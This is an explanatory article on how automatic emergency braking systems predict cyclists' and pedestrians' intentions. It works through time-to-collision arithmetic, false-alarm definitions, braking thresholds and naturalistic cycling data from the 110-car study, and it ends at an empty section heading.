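# Reading Cyclists' and Pedestrians' Intentions in Pre-Collision Systems, and the False Alarms That Follow from Misreading Them

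## Pre-collision systems, intention and false alarms

A pre-collision system is equipment in a car that predicts a collision and warns the driver, brakes, or does both. Forward collision warning only warns the driver, while automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver. When the obstacle is a stationary car, the prediction depends mostly on distance and speed. Cyclists and pedestrians are harder to predict because they can stop, turn or set off within a step or two, so the prediction depends on what they intend to do. A wrong prediction can make the car brake unnecessarily, too late, or not at all.

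### From sensor to brake

UN Regulation 152, the international rule on emergency braking in cars and vans, requires the system to detect an imminent forward collision, warn the driver, and brake if the driver does not respond. Its text appears in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a draft for public consultation. The braking demand must reach at least 5 m/s², enough to slow the car by 18 km/h every second. The warning should normally come at least 0.8 seconds before the braking when the obstacle is another car, but the two may start together for a crossing pedestrian or cyclist. The driver can override the system at any moment, for instance by steering or flooring the accelerator.

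Prediction comes between detection and warning, and the regulation leaves it to the manufacturer. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) built a deliberately simple AEB, with every step visible, to run on recorded traffic. The software receives the position, speed and acceleration of every road user within a 60-degree field of view that reaches 200 metres ahead, whereas a production car would sense its surroundings with cameras, radar or lidar (ranging by laser). It projects the current motion of the car and each road user up to five seconds ahead and computes the smallest distance between their outlines. If that distance falls to zero, the software registers a predicted collision. Once the prediction has persisted for more than 0.3 seconds, partial braking begins when less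 than 1.6 seconds remain before the collision, and full braking when less than 0.6 seconds remain. Both braking thresholds come from PreSafe, an early commercial system of 2009.

The software assumes that a cyclist moving towards the road will keep moving in the same way, and nothing in that chain represents what the cyclist plans to do. This assumption works well enough for most objects over a second or two.

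All this is driver assistance, in which a person drives and the equipment acts only at the end. TRL's *Bus Safety Standard*, a summary of British research on city buses, puts the intervention in the last few seconds before impact, much later than a driver would normally brake. In an automated vehicle, by contrast, software does all the driving, at least within set limits, so there is nobody to warn. The software adjusts the vehicle's speed continuously, so it can slow slightly for a cyclist whose intention is unclear and speed up again once the cyclist has stopped. A misreading therefore causes hesitation or a needless stop rather than an alarm. If the software misses the cyclist altogether, no driver can correct the error unless a safety operator is on board and reacts in time.

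### Time-to-collision, lateral position and overlap

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 2 seconds. Only movement along the car's direction of travel counts towards the closing speed, so it equals the car's speed when a cyclist crosses at right angles, and the difference between the two speeds when a cyclist rides ahead in the same lane. In *Modeling Drivers’ Strategy When Overtaking Cyclists in the Presence of Oncoming Traffic* (Rasch and Dozza, 2022), drivers on a test track approached a robot cyclist from behind at 70 km/h while it was travelling at 20 km/h. The closing speed is 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, so a gap of 23.6 metres gives a TTC of 1.7 seconds.

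Dividing distance by speed gives a time for anything ahead, whether or not the car will hit it. Someone waiting on the pavement 20 metres up the road yields the same 2 seconds as someone standing in the lane. The two differ in lateral position, meaning how far to the side of the car's path each person is. This distance is usually large. Toyota's *Development of Standard Bicyclist Crash Scenarios*, which drew on a year of recordings from 110 drivers, found that the median cyclist riding parallel to the car was 3.9 metres away on the right side and 4.4 metres away on the left.

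Overlap describes how much of the car's width would strike the person, and engineers measure it in two ways. For a cyclist riding ahead, it is the share of the car's width in line with the bicycle. Rasch and Dozza set their robot cyclist at a median overlap of 16 per cent in some runs and minus 30 per cent in others, where a negative figure means clear space between the car and the bicycle. For a person crossing, overlap gives the point of impact. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of a US rule for vehicles built from September 2029, defines it as the percentage of the car's width that the pedestrian has crossed at contact.

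An overlap of 25 per cent on a car 1.8 metres wide puts the impact 45 centimetres in from the car's edge. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h, the speed in most of the standard's crossing tests, covers that distance in about a third of a second, so a system that waited until the pedestrian was in front of the car would have only that long to act before impact. To act earlier, it has to rely on a prediction about someone who is still outside the car's path.

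### Intention, motion and path

Intention is what a pedestrian or cyclist plans to do, such as cross or wait. Present motion is their current position, speed and direction, all of which sensors can measure. The path is what they went on to do, which a recording shows afterwards. Near a kerb, knowing one of these often does not tell you the others, though people often talk as if it did.

If two cyclists ride towards a road at the same speed, one intending to cross and the other to wait at the edge, their motion is identical until one of them starts to slow. A forecast based only on motion must treat them alike. If the rider who meant to cross then notices the car and stops, both riders leave the same recorded path, although they had opposite plans. An engineer who scores a predictor against that path can tell whether the forecast came true, but not whether the software inferred the rider's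 plan correctly.

Knight, Dodd and colleagues (2022), in *The Transport for London Bus Safety Standard*, tested a prototype AEB on a bus and found that it worked best when the impact would have come near the middle of the front. They attribute this partly to pedestrians' ability to speed up, slow down or turn quickly and without warning, even after long and accurate tracking. The system therefore does not brake until the pedestrian is about to enter the path of the bus, since earlier braking would mean more braking for people who were going to stop anyway. Similar uncertainty arises near the far edge, because a pedestrian who is almost across can escape by hurrying.

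### The four outcomes

Engineers sort what a pre-collision system does by two facts: whether it intervened, and whether an intervention was required.

| | The system warns or brakes | The system does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention required** | Correct braking or warning (true positive) | Missed intervention (false negative) |
| **Intervention not required** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct restraint (true negative) |

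Necessary braking that comes too late counts as a missed intervention. The outcomes in the four cells differ greatly in severity. A missed intervention can kill the person in the road. A false alarm usually causes discomfort and some loss of trust, but Betschinske and Peters point out that a car that brakes for no visible reason may also be hit from behind. On a bus, needless braking is itself a hazard because passengers stand or sit without seat belts.

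Warnings and emergency stops also need separate tables. The safety researcher Nils Lubbe, whose 2014 thesis Knight and colleagues discuss at length, preferred to repeat the whole classification for each kind of intervention. One reason comes from Källhammer, whom they also cite, and who argued that a warning's usefulness matters more than its technical truth. Collisions are so rare that a warning that sounded only when a collision was certain would hardly ever sound, and drivers would never learn how to respond to it. On this view, some technically false warnings are worth having. The argument does not apply to braking. Knight and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone wanting the brakes to be applied in a truly false alarm, except perhaps as a short pulse that serves as a warning.

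### Three readings of "required"

People disagree about when an intervention was required, and the table works only if they agree. Betschinske and Peters distinguish three readings in the literature. On the user-centred reading, an intervention is required when it matches what the user expects of the system. On the criticality-centred reading, the need for one depends on the level of danger, which a measure such as TTC is supposed to capture. On the outcome-centred reading, which they trace to Lubbe, an intervention is required only if a collision would otherwise have followed.

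For example, suppose a car is travelling along a street at 36 km/h and a cyclist is riding towards the kerb at 18 km/h, on course to reach the middle of the car's path just as the car does. When the car is 16 metres from that point, the TTC is 1.6 seconds and the cyclist has 8 metres to go. The simple AEB described earlier now begins partial braking. But the cyclist had always meant to wait, and stops at the kerb, two metres short of where the paths would have crossed.

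Judged by outcome, this was a false alarm, because without the braking the car would have passed about a metre from the front wheel. That judgement depends on what would have happened if the car had not slowed, which nobody observed. Betschinske and Peters reconstruct it by letting the car continue along its actual route at the acceleration it had when the software predicted the collision, then comparing the result with the cyclist's recorded path. This assumes that the cyclist would have done the same whatever the car did. They defend the assumption on the ground that the forecast covers five seconds at most and concerns objects in front of the car, but it looks weak for somebody at a kerb. A rider who meant to wait may well go ahead once the car slows down, and the reconstruction will then contain a collision that was never going to happen, so the false alarm is recorded in the table as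 correct braking.

Whether the scene was dangerous depends on the measure. A TTC of 1.6 seconds is short, so braking looks right. But the cyclist had six metres in which to stop, which takes a deceleration of about 2 m/s², and by that measure there was little danger. If the same cyclist had kept up speed until two metres from the kerb, stopping would have taken about 6 m/s², an emergency stop for a bicycle. Most people would call that dangerous, even though it would also end without a collision. In a 2014 dissertation quoted by Betschinske and Peters, Helmer conceded that "no generally accepted or universally applicable definition of 'dangerous' exists".

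Users' expectations depend on what they have seen and how they usually drive. A driver who had watched the cyclist begin to slow would find the braking pointless, while one who had been looking in the mirror might be grateful for it. Knight and colleagues observe that a driver who regularly brakes late and hard will call an intervention premature where a cautious driver would not. Their own judgement of a very similar scene also varies. One of their examples of a false activation is a pedestrian who walks quickly to the kerb, takes one step off it and steps back. Later they accept that even braking would be warranted if the pedestrian stops at the last possible moment, because the driver would see the risk and understand the reaction. They also report that Seiniger and colleagues proposed treating such cases as a "near miss", a grey zone between wanted and unwanted reactions.

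Two test teams could therefore watch the same hundred braking events and report different numbers of false alarms without either making a mistake. The outcome-centred definition will usually give the higher number, since it counts every near miss as a false alarm.

### Why a false alarm happens

Rasch and Dozza also distinguish between technical and perceived false alarms. A technical false alarm occurs when, for example, a sensor detects an obstacle that does not exist. A perceived one occurs when the driver finds the warning or braking unjustified, whether or not the danger was real. This can happen even when the equipment works correctly. For example, the car may be on course to hit a cyclist, but the driver has known this for some time and is already dealing with it. Rasch and Dozza connect this judgement with the comfort zone, the range of situations in which a driver feels no discomfort.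 Once the driver has left that zone, an intervention tends to seem justified regardless of the physical measurements. Inside it, the warning is a nuisance, and a driver who is annoyed often enough may switch the system off and lose its protection.

A single event can be both a technical and a perceived false alarm, because "technical" describes the equipment and "perceived" describes the driver's opinion. The cyclist at the kerb shows that technical false alarms need to be divided further. The system detected a real cyclist and measured position and speed correctly, but wrongly predicted that a rider who meant to stop would cross. This is misread intention, whereas a detection error is a mistake about what is there.

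Knight and colleagues drove a bus with the prototype AEB for 399 kilometres around London, with the system recording its decisions but disconnected from the brakes. It would have braked 17 times. The prototype had not yet had its final tuning, so the count is a poor guide to finished products, but the test does show what kinds of error can occur. Some activations had no obvious cause on the video. In others, a pedestrian had been moving on a possible collision course and then stopped, changed direction or turned back. Others occurred while the bus was steering round a corner or in towards a stop, when people or fixed objects on the kerb were briefly in line with it. In those cases the system mispredicted the path of the bus, and the pedestrians' intentions had little to do with the error. The rest occurred as the bus moved off from rest and briefly gained on the cyclists or the bus ahead.

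These errors need different fixes. If radar detects an object where the camera shows an empty road, comparing the two may reveal that the detection is false. But comparing sensors can't show whether a cyclist they both track perfectly is about to stop. Missed interventions can also result from either kind of error. The software may fail to detect a pedestrian, or may detect her but wrongly predict that she will wait.

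The four-cell table shows none of this, because it records whether the system was right to act but not why it acted. Betschinske and Peters give the example of a system that brakes for a "ghost object" in a scene that happens to look critical for another reason. A reviewer who watches the recording without knowing which object triggered the braking may well mark it as correct.

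## The braking deadline and the arithmetic of false alarms

The length of road a car needs in order to stop sets a deadline for reading a cyclist's intention. Before the deadline, the system can keep watching for signs that the cyclist will wait. After it, braking can reduce the speed of an impact but no longer prevent it. The stopping distance is the road the car covers before the brakes act plus the road it covers while slowing:

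stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Dividing by the speed turns this distance into a TTC:

TTC at the deadline = delay + speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) that brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds covers 2.78 metres during the delay and 12.06 metres while braking, or 14.8 metres in total. To stop before impact, the system must therefore trigger braking at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.07 seconds at the latest.

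Both assumptions are realistic for a good car on a dry road. The simulated system in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) has the same 0.2-second delay. For deceleration, *Certainty and Critical Speed for Decision Making* (López Rosado, Chien and colleagues, 2016) reports 426 track runs of one car towards a crossing mannequin. The car's braking peaked at about 10 m/s² but took 0.72 seconds to build up, so the average stop was as long as one at a steady 6 m/s². The curve fitted to the stopping distances gives 13.8 metres at 50 km/h, a metre less than the calculation. A car that only just reached the 5 m/s² in Regulation 152 would need 22.1 metres, and its system would have to trigger the brakes at a TTC of 1.59 seconds.

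### What the cyclist can still do

Suppose a cyclist is approaching at right angles at 5.2 m/s (about 19 km/h), on course to reach the middle of the car's path just as the car does. At the deadline, the last moment when the car can avoid a collision by braking, the cyclist's front wheel is 5.6 metres from the middle of the path. The cyclist can still avoid the collision too, because braking at 3 m/s² stops the bicycle in 4.5 metres, which leaves the wheel about 15 centimetres clear of the side of a car 1.8 metres wide.

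The figure of 3 m/s² comes from *How do different micro-mobility vehicles affect longitudinal control?* (Dozza, Li and colleagues, 2023), in which 34 volunteers rode at 17 to 20 km/h and then braked. On an ordinary bicycle they averaged 1.5 m/s² when braking comfortably and 3.0 m/s² when braking as late and hard as possible before a line on the ground. When an experimenter unexpectedly told them to stop, they averaged 3.6 m/s². Individual riders varied widely, and most were in their twenties. Even when the stop was planned, they overran the line in 14 per cent of trials on the ordinary bicycle, so some cyclists who intend to wait would end up in front of the car.

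How hard a rider brakes determines whether the car can recognise in time that the rider plans to stop. To stop just short of the car's path, a rider who brakes comfortably must start 1.9 seconds before the car arrives, and by the car's braking deadline has slowed from 5.2 to 3.9 m/s, which sensors can detect. A rider who brakes at 3 m/s² can wait until 1.04 seconds before the car arrives, 0.03 seconds after the deadline, and until then moves exactly like a rider who is going to cross.

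Most cyclists probably slow down earlier than that. In recordings of everyday rides, *Enhancing Car-Following Models with Bike Dynamics for Improved Traffic Simulation* (2025) found median decelerations of 0.29 m/s² for slow riders and 0.44 m/s² for fast ones. But those medians cover every kind of slowing, so they are weak evidence of how cyclists brake in the last few metres before a kerb. The calculation shows only that a system cannot identify late brakers from their motion in time. The number of false alarms depends on how many cyclists brake that late.

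The type of vehicle also matters. Even when braking hard, Dozza and colleagues' volunteers decelerated at only 2.2 m/s² on an e-scooter. At that rate, a rider travelling at 5.2 m/s needs 6.1 metres to stop, so one who is still at full speed at the deadline will probably enter the car's path. If the software misclassified the e-scooter as a bicycle, it would overestimate the rider's chance of stopping.

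### Pedestrians and faster cars

A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h on the same collision course is 1.5 metres from the middle of the path at the deadline, or just under 60 centimetres from the side of the car. López Rosado and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which pedestrians slowed at 1.5 m/s² on average and 2.5 m/s² at most. At either rate she stops within a single step. Stopping at the average rate takes 64 centimetres, which leaves her a few centimetres inside the car's path, and stopping at the highest rate takes 39 centimetres, which keeps her out of it.

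Laboratory work on walking supports distances of about this length. In *Association of Arch Stiffness with Plantar Impulse Distribution*, volunteers who heard a bell as one foot landed had to stop on the next 50-centimetre section of the walkway. But the formula is only a rough guide for pedestrians. *Kinematic Characterization of Micro-Mobility Vehicles During Evasive Maneuvers* (2023), a test-track study of 40 riders, found that a simple braking model fitted most vehicles well but not pedestrians.

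A faster car has to decide earlier, while the other person is still further away:

| Car's speed and braking | Stopping distance | TTC at the deadline | Cyclist's distance from the middle of the path | Pedestrian's distance from the middle of the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h, 8 m/s² | 6.0 m | 0.72 s | 3.7 m | 1.0 m |
| 50 km/h, 8 m/s² | 14.8 m | 1.07 s | 5.6 m | 1.5 m |
| 70 km/h, 8 m/s² | 27.5 m | 1.42 s | 7.4 m | 2.0 m |
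| 50 km/h, 5 m/s² | 22.1 m | 1.59 s | 8.3 m | 2.2 m |

To stop clear of the car, the cyclist has to start braking at least 5.4 metres from the middle of the car's path, and the pedestrian has to start stopping 1.3 to 1.5 metres from it. When the car is travelling at 30 km/h, both are already closer than that at its braking deadline. If they are still moving steadily at that point, they can no longer stop in time, so their motion more or less shows that they will enter the car's path. Above about 48 km/h, the car's deadline comes while the cyclist can still stop.

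Designers can choose whether to account for the cyclist's ability to avoid a collision. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) simulated both policies. One version began emergency braking only when neither the car nor the cyclist could avoid the collision by an evasive manoeuvre, while another ignored what the cyclist could do. The first policy avoids a false alarm whenever a cyclist stops late, but it is more dangerous at high speed. At 70 km/h, a car that waited until the cyclist in the table could no longer stop would begin braking 0.38 seconds after its own deadline. If the cyclist kept going, the car would hit them at about 39 km/h.

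López Rosado and colleagues turn the same reasoning into a probability. When the car reaches the last point at which it can stop, the pedestrian may walk on at the same speed or slow down at any rate up to 1.5 m/s². She could therefore be anywhere along a stretch of ground when the car arrives, and the certainty of a collision is the share of that stretch that lies in the car's path. The faster the car, the longer it takes to stop and the longer the stretch. High certainty then requires a pedestrian who is already very close to the path, but someone that close could walk out of the far side before the car arrives. On these assumptions, a system that requires 95 per cent certainty can avoid the collision only below 58.5 km/h. This limit does not depend on walking speed, but it drops quickly if pedestrians can slow down faster than 1.5 m/s².

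The car in their tests behaved much as if it applied such a limit. At 40 km/h and below, it generally braked in time to stop. Above that speed, it sometimes braked too late, and starting 0.2 seconds earlier would have prevented 73 per cent of the collisions. It also never braked for a mannequin that came close to its path without entering it.

A warning must come earlier than automatic braking because the driver needs time to react. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. That early, people's movement gives very little indication of whether they will cross. In dashboard-camera recordings from Toronto, they found that 38 per cent of people who later crossed were moving towards the road four seconds beforehand, compared with 30 per cent of those who did not cross. The difference grew only in the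 last two seconds.

### The threshold for braking

If the system can't know what the cyclist will do, it has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability of a collision if the car does not brake, C_miss the cost of a missed intervention and C_false the cost of a false alarm. Not braking has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, assuming that it always prevents the collision. Braking is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which can be rearranged as:

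brake when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed intervention is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1 per cent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 20 cyclists who reach the deadline at full speed goes on to cross. That 5 per cent chance is below the first threshold, so the car should not brake for them. It is above the second, so a car using that threshold should brake every time, and 19 of every 20 interventions will be false alarms. A high proportion of false alarms therefore does not prove that a designer has set the threshold badly.

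*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* uses a collision-probability threshold of 0.5. Under a rule that minimizes expected harm, this threshold would be right only if unnecessary braking and failing to brake were equally harmful. The system also applies a second check before braking, which makes it even less likely to brake.

The harm done by a missed intervention depends on the car's speed. López Rosado and colleagues quote a formula for a pedestrian's risk of death, based on 492 German crashes. For a 40-year-old, it gives 6 per cent at an impact speed of 50 km/h and 30 per cent at 70 km/h. If deaths were the only harm counted, a missed intervention would be five times as harmful at 70 km/h, and a braking threshold of 1 per cent would fall to about 0.2 per cent. López Rosado and colleagues therefore suggest that a fast car could brake on less certainty, since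 even a late reduction in speed prevents some injuries. But this lowers the threshold at the speeds where the prediction is least reliable.

A false alarm can harm people inside and behind the car. *Examining the Full Safety Picture of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, describes an analysis of more than 8,000 braking responses from pedestrian tests. Some were abrupt enough to move the occupants out of position, which could make a seat belt less effective if a crash followed. A cyclist behind the car is also at risk. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024) reports a demonstration in which a co-author rode a bicycle simulator behind a virtual car at nearly 30 km/h. She began to slow 1.0 to 1.6 seconds after the car did, by which time a real bicycle would have covered 8 to 13 metres. Those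 distances leave little room for a cyclist who follows closely, although a demonstration with one rider cannot show how often such crashes happen.

Driver assistance and automated vehicles seem to use different thresholds. *Vision Zero* (2019), by researchers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, states that manufacturers tune AEB for an extremely low rate of false alarms and accept more missed interventions. Berge and colleagues believe that developers of automated vehicles usually do the opposite. They cite driverless shuttles that braked when cyclists overtook them, and one route where staff had to cut the roadside grass because it kept triggering emergency stops. The rule offers a reason for the difference. A human driver may still brake when AEB does not, which lowers the probability of a collision and weakens the case for intervening.

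### When almost every encounter is harmless

The base rate, the share of encounters that require braking, is very low, and this affects even an accurate system. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a car has a million encounters with cyclists and pedestrians, and that one in 10,000 requires braking. The system catches 95 per cent of the dangerous encounters and brakes by mistake in 1 per cent of the others.

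| | Encounters | The system brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Braking required | 100 | 95 |
| Braking not required | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The system brakes 10,094 times, and only 95 of those are correct. That is about 105 false alarms for each correct intervention, even though the system is right in 99 per cent of encounters. A driver who had 50 such encounters a day would have the car brake unnecessarily about every other day. To have only one false alarm for each correct intervention, the system could brake wrongly in only about one in 10,500 harmless encounters.

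Such a system, with 95 correct interventions and 9,999 false alarms, is worth having only if a missed intervention does more than 105 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true when a missed intervention means a death. But the calculation is valid only if the thousandth false alarm does the same harm as the first, and the driver has not switched the system off by then.

Simulated results can replace the invented error rates. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) tests a backup braking system for an automated vehicle that uses a single lidar. In simulated crossings, the system braked in 75.8 per cent of the avoidable collisions and 1.12 per cent of the harmless trials. With a base rate of one in 10,000, those rates would produce about 148 false alarms for each correct intervention. The real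 ratio could be much lower, since many street encounters, such as passing someone walking along the far pavement, are easier to judge than a simulated crossing.

Betschinske and Peters obtained a far better ratio when they ran their simple AEB on recorded traffic, even though the system predicts from motion alone. Of the 204 braking events they evaluated, 36 followed a correct collision prediction and 168 a false one, which is fewer than five false alarms per correct intervention. The events involved cars as well as cyclists and pedestrians. More importantly, their reconstruction leaves out the driver's own braking, so it counts many situations that drivers handle every day as collisions. Counting only cases in which the driver would not have reacted would lower the base rate and make the ratio worse.

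### What moving the threshold can do

Berge and colleagues analyse needless braking with signal detection theory, in which each encounter gets a score for how dangerous it looks. Dangerous encounters score higher on average than safe ones, but the two groups' scores overlap. The system brakes when the score passes a threshold. The measure of how well the system can tell the groups apart is d′, the distance between their average scores in standard deviations. Moving the threshold does not change d′.

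They illustrate this with a hypothetical vehicle with a d′ of 1.65. With a low threshold, it misses only 1 per cent of real hazards but brakes in 75 per cent of harmless cases. With the same sensors and software but a high threshold, it misses 75 per cent of real hazards and brakes in 1 per cent of harmless cases.

The invented system above is much better, with a d′ of about 4. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, its designers can choose among settings like these:

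| Dangerous encounters caught | Harmless encounters with braking | False alarms per correct intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 505 |
| 95% | 1% | 105 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 1.7 |

A driver might tolerate the last setting, but it misses two in five dangerous encounters. No setting catches 95 per cent of dangerous encounters while braking in only 0.01 per cent of harmless ones. Doing both would require a d′ of more than 5, and therefore better information about the person at the kerb.

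A TTC threshold involves the same trade-off. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a study in which AEB avoided more pedestrian collisions when it triggered at a higher TTC, but warns that setting the threshold too high makes the system hypersensitive. The study also found that a shorter system delay avoided more collisions. Cutting the delay is better than raising the threshold because it moves the braking deadline closer to the impact, which gives the system more time to observe the pedestrian.

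AEB cannot prevent some collisions, whatever threshold it uses. In *An open simulation approach to identify chances and limitations*, Seiniger, Bartels and colleagues (2013) modelled pedestrians who run out from behind an obstruction. They concluded that there will probably always be car speeds at which AEB cannot prevent these collisions, because the pedestrian can appear after the braking deadline has passed.

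### Braking earlier and more gently

The Mobileye researchers propose a system that limits how abruptly the braking force can change, so that a false alarm neither jolts the driver nor surprises the car behind. This gentler braking lowers C_false, so the system can use a lower threshold and miss fewer collisions. Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument, but it follows directly from the rule.

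Gentle braking also gives the system more time to decide. The simulated systems in *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* braked at 4 m/s² before emergency braking at 9 m/s², with the first stage beginning at a TTC of between 1.5 and 0.5 seconds. Suppose the car travelling at 50 km/h decides on 4 m/s² at a TTC of 1.5 seconds, and each change in braking takes 0.2 seconds to act. It can then delay the decision on full braking for nearly 0.6 seconds longer than a car that has not slowed. By that point, the late-braking cyclist has lost almost a third of their speed, and the two intentions that looked identical at the original deadline are easy to tell apart. If the cyclist is stopping, the car can release the brakes, having lost about 12 km/h.

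Braking at a TTC of 1.5 seconds leads to more interventions. More cyclists still have room to stop at that point, so the car will slow for many who would have waited anyway. This is ordinary cautious driving for an automated vehicle, but a human driver would find it hard to ignore repeated braking at 4 m/s² for cyclists who then stop.

### Falls without a collision

All these calculations treat a cyclist who stops in time as safe, but braking hard can throw the rider off. One of Dozza and colleagues' volunteers crashed during the trials and was slightly injured, even though there was no traffic to avoid. Under an outcome-centred count, a cyclist who falls while braking for a car that never touches them has not been in a collision, so any braking by the car would be a false alarm.

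Reijne, Dehkordi and colleagues (2022), in *A Modelling Study to Examine Threat Assessment Algorithms Performance*, compared a time-to-collision (TTC) threshold with a mechanical model of whether the cyclist could brake without losing balance. For a crossing on a flat, dry road, they varied the bicycle's starting distance from 2 to 21 metres and its speed from 5 to 45 km/h. A threshold of 1.2 seconds agreed with the model in 91 per cent of the combinations. The other 9 per cent were all encounters that the threshold classed as safe and the model classed as unsafe. These percentages count every combination equally, so they don't indicate how often cyclists fall in traffic.

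The mismatch arises because a faster cyclist must brake harder at the same TTC. The deceleration needed to stop by the crossing point is the cyclist's speed divided by twice the time left. With 1.3 seconds left, a rider at 19 km/h needs a moderate 2 m/s². A rider at 40 km/h needs 4.3 m/s², more than Dozza and colleagues' volunteers averaged when braking as hard as they could.

The braking rule can take falls into account. If a fall is as harmful as a collision, and braking by the car would prevent either, p becomes the probability that the cyclist is hit or falls. With a threshold of 1 per cent, the car should then brake for a cyclist who has a 0.5 per cent chance of being hit and a 2 per cent chance of falling, although the risk of a collision alone would not justify braking. The assumption that the car's braking prevents the fall is the weak point, because a cyclist who is already braking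 hard when the car begins to slow may fall anyway. The car would have to act before the cyclist felt any need to brake.

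## Cyclists' timing, position and speed as recorded from cars

How early a car can detect danger depends on how fast cyclists ride, how far they keep from cars and how they set off. Naturalistic data, recorded in ordinary traffic without any task set by researchers, can supply all three. One large American source is the 110-car study, which the Transportation Active Safety Institute (TASI) in Indianapolis carried out with Toyota's support.

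### The 110-car study

In *Pedestrian Behavior Analysis Using 110-Car Naturalistic Driving Data in USA*, Du, Yang and colleagues describe how, from 865 people who answered advertisements, they chose 116 drivers who roughly matched the local population. The drivers used their own cars as usual, with a shop-bought camera behind the mirror. The camera came on with the car, filmed a 120-degree view of the road ahead at 30 frames per second, and logged the car's position once a second. It had no radar or lidar, so researchers had to work out every distance to a cyclist from the video.

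Sources disagree about when the recordings were made. Fu, Tian and colleagues give 2011 and 2012 in *Bicycle Speed Analysis for Assessment of Bicyclist Pre-Collision System*. But Du and colleagues, who wrote while the cameras were still running, say the study began in March 2012 and was to last a year, and TASI itself gives a 12-month period between 2012 and 2013. The later dates are almost certainly right. By the end, the cars had covered about 1.44 million miles (2.3 million kilometres).

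There was too much video for people to watch, so software searched it first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Bicyclist detection in large scale naturalistic driving video*, used movement to find parts of the picture that might show a cyclist and a fast filter to discard most of them. Three detectors, each trained on a different pose, then classified what remained, and people removed the false detections. The search for pedestrians in the same recordings indicates the scale: software cut 1.7 billion frames to about 2 million, and human reviewers cut those to 9,097 short videos.

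Human checking removes false detections, but it can't restore cyclists the software missed. A rider who came into view for half a second from behind a parked van was probably less likely to be detected than one who rode in the open for ten seconds. If so, the data under-represent the encounters that leave a car the least time to react.

### Normal cycling as a yardstick

*Vehicle-Bicyclist Dynamic Position Extracted From Naturalistic Driving Videos* (Liu, Fujishiro and colleagues, 2017) mapped normal cycling by time to collision (TTC), lateral position and speed. Harmless encounters are common, while dangerous ones are too rare to study in large numbers. Engineers who know where cyclists normally are in relation to a car can treat a departure from that pattern as a sign of danger, without having to infer what the rider intends. Toyota describes the result as a bell-shaped region in front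 of the car, in which a cyclist counts as abnormal and dangerous.

Such a map needs both TTC and lateral position. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h behind a cyclist riding the same way at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s). The closing speed is 8.3 m/s, so at a gap of 16.6 metres the TTC is 2 seconds. If the cyclist is 3.9 metres to the right of the middle of the car's path, about 2.6 metres separate the side of the car from the handlebar. The cyclist would have to swerve sideways at 1.3 m/s for the whole 2 seconds to be hit. If the cyclist is only half a metre from the middle, the car will hit them in 2 seconds unless somebody acts. A warning based on TTC alone would sound in both cases, and every other time a car overtook a bicycle, because TTC falls towards zero as the car catches up.

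Du and colleagues' analysts marked 773 of the 9,097 pedestrian videos as potential conflicts, and the share varied with the pedestrian's direction of movement. It was 19.6 per cent for pedestrians crossing the road, 4.5 per cent for those walking with the traffic and 2.9 per cent for those walking against it. These labels were the analysts' judgements. The average TTC in the conflicts was 3.8 seconds, so in most of them a driver still had time to brake normally.

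Judging danger by how unusual a cyclist's position is can mislead, because an unusual position is not always dangerous. The region in front of the car is also empty partly because drivers steer round cyclists or slow down behind them. A driver about to overtake may briefly have a cyclist inside that region, and a warning then would be a false alarm. The opposite error, a missed warning, can occur at the kerb, where a rider waiting to cross is in a normal position until setting off.

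### Speeds along and across the road

Fu and colleagues measured the speed of 895 cyclists in the 110-car recordings. They separated riders who crossed without slowing (ride-through) from those who crossed from a stop or after slowing down (ride-out).

| Cyclist's movement | Cases | Average speed | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the road | 615 | 5.59 m/s (20 km/h) | 4.1–6.9 m/s |
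| Ride-through crossing | 162 | 5.23 m/s (19 km/h) | 3.9–6.3 m/s |
| Ride-out crossing | 118 | 3.50 m/s (13 km/h) | 2.8–4.0 m/s |

Riders going the same way as the car and riders coming towards it were equally fast. Among crossing cyclists, three-quarters of the ride-out group averaged less than 4.0 m/s, while about three-quarters of the ride-through group averaged more, so a single typical crossing speed would describe neither group well.

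The measurements were fairly rough. A reviewer chose two frames of the video, compared them with satellite and street-level pictures, and marked the cyclist's position in each frame on a map. The speed was the distance between the two positions divided by the time between the frames. If the distance is wrong by one metre over an interval of two seconds, the speed is wrong by 0.5 m/s. Such errors should largely cancel out in an average of hundreds of riders, but they make the extremes doubtful. The highest recorded speed, for example, was 18.3 m/s (66 km/h), which would be remarkable even for a racer.

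Toyota gives a much higher median speed from the same project, 16.7 mph (7.5 m/s), which is faster than three-quarters of the riders whom Fu and colleagues measured along the road. Toyota says only that its estimate applies to "limited conditions", so the better documented figures from Fu and colleagues are safer to use. In the example above, a cyclist speed of 7.5 m/s would raise the TTC at the same gap from 2 to 2.6 seconds.

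### Riders who are starting off

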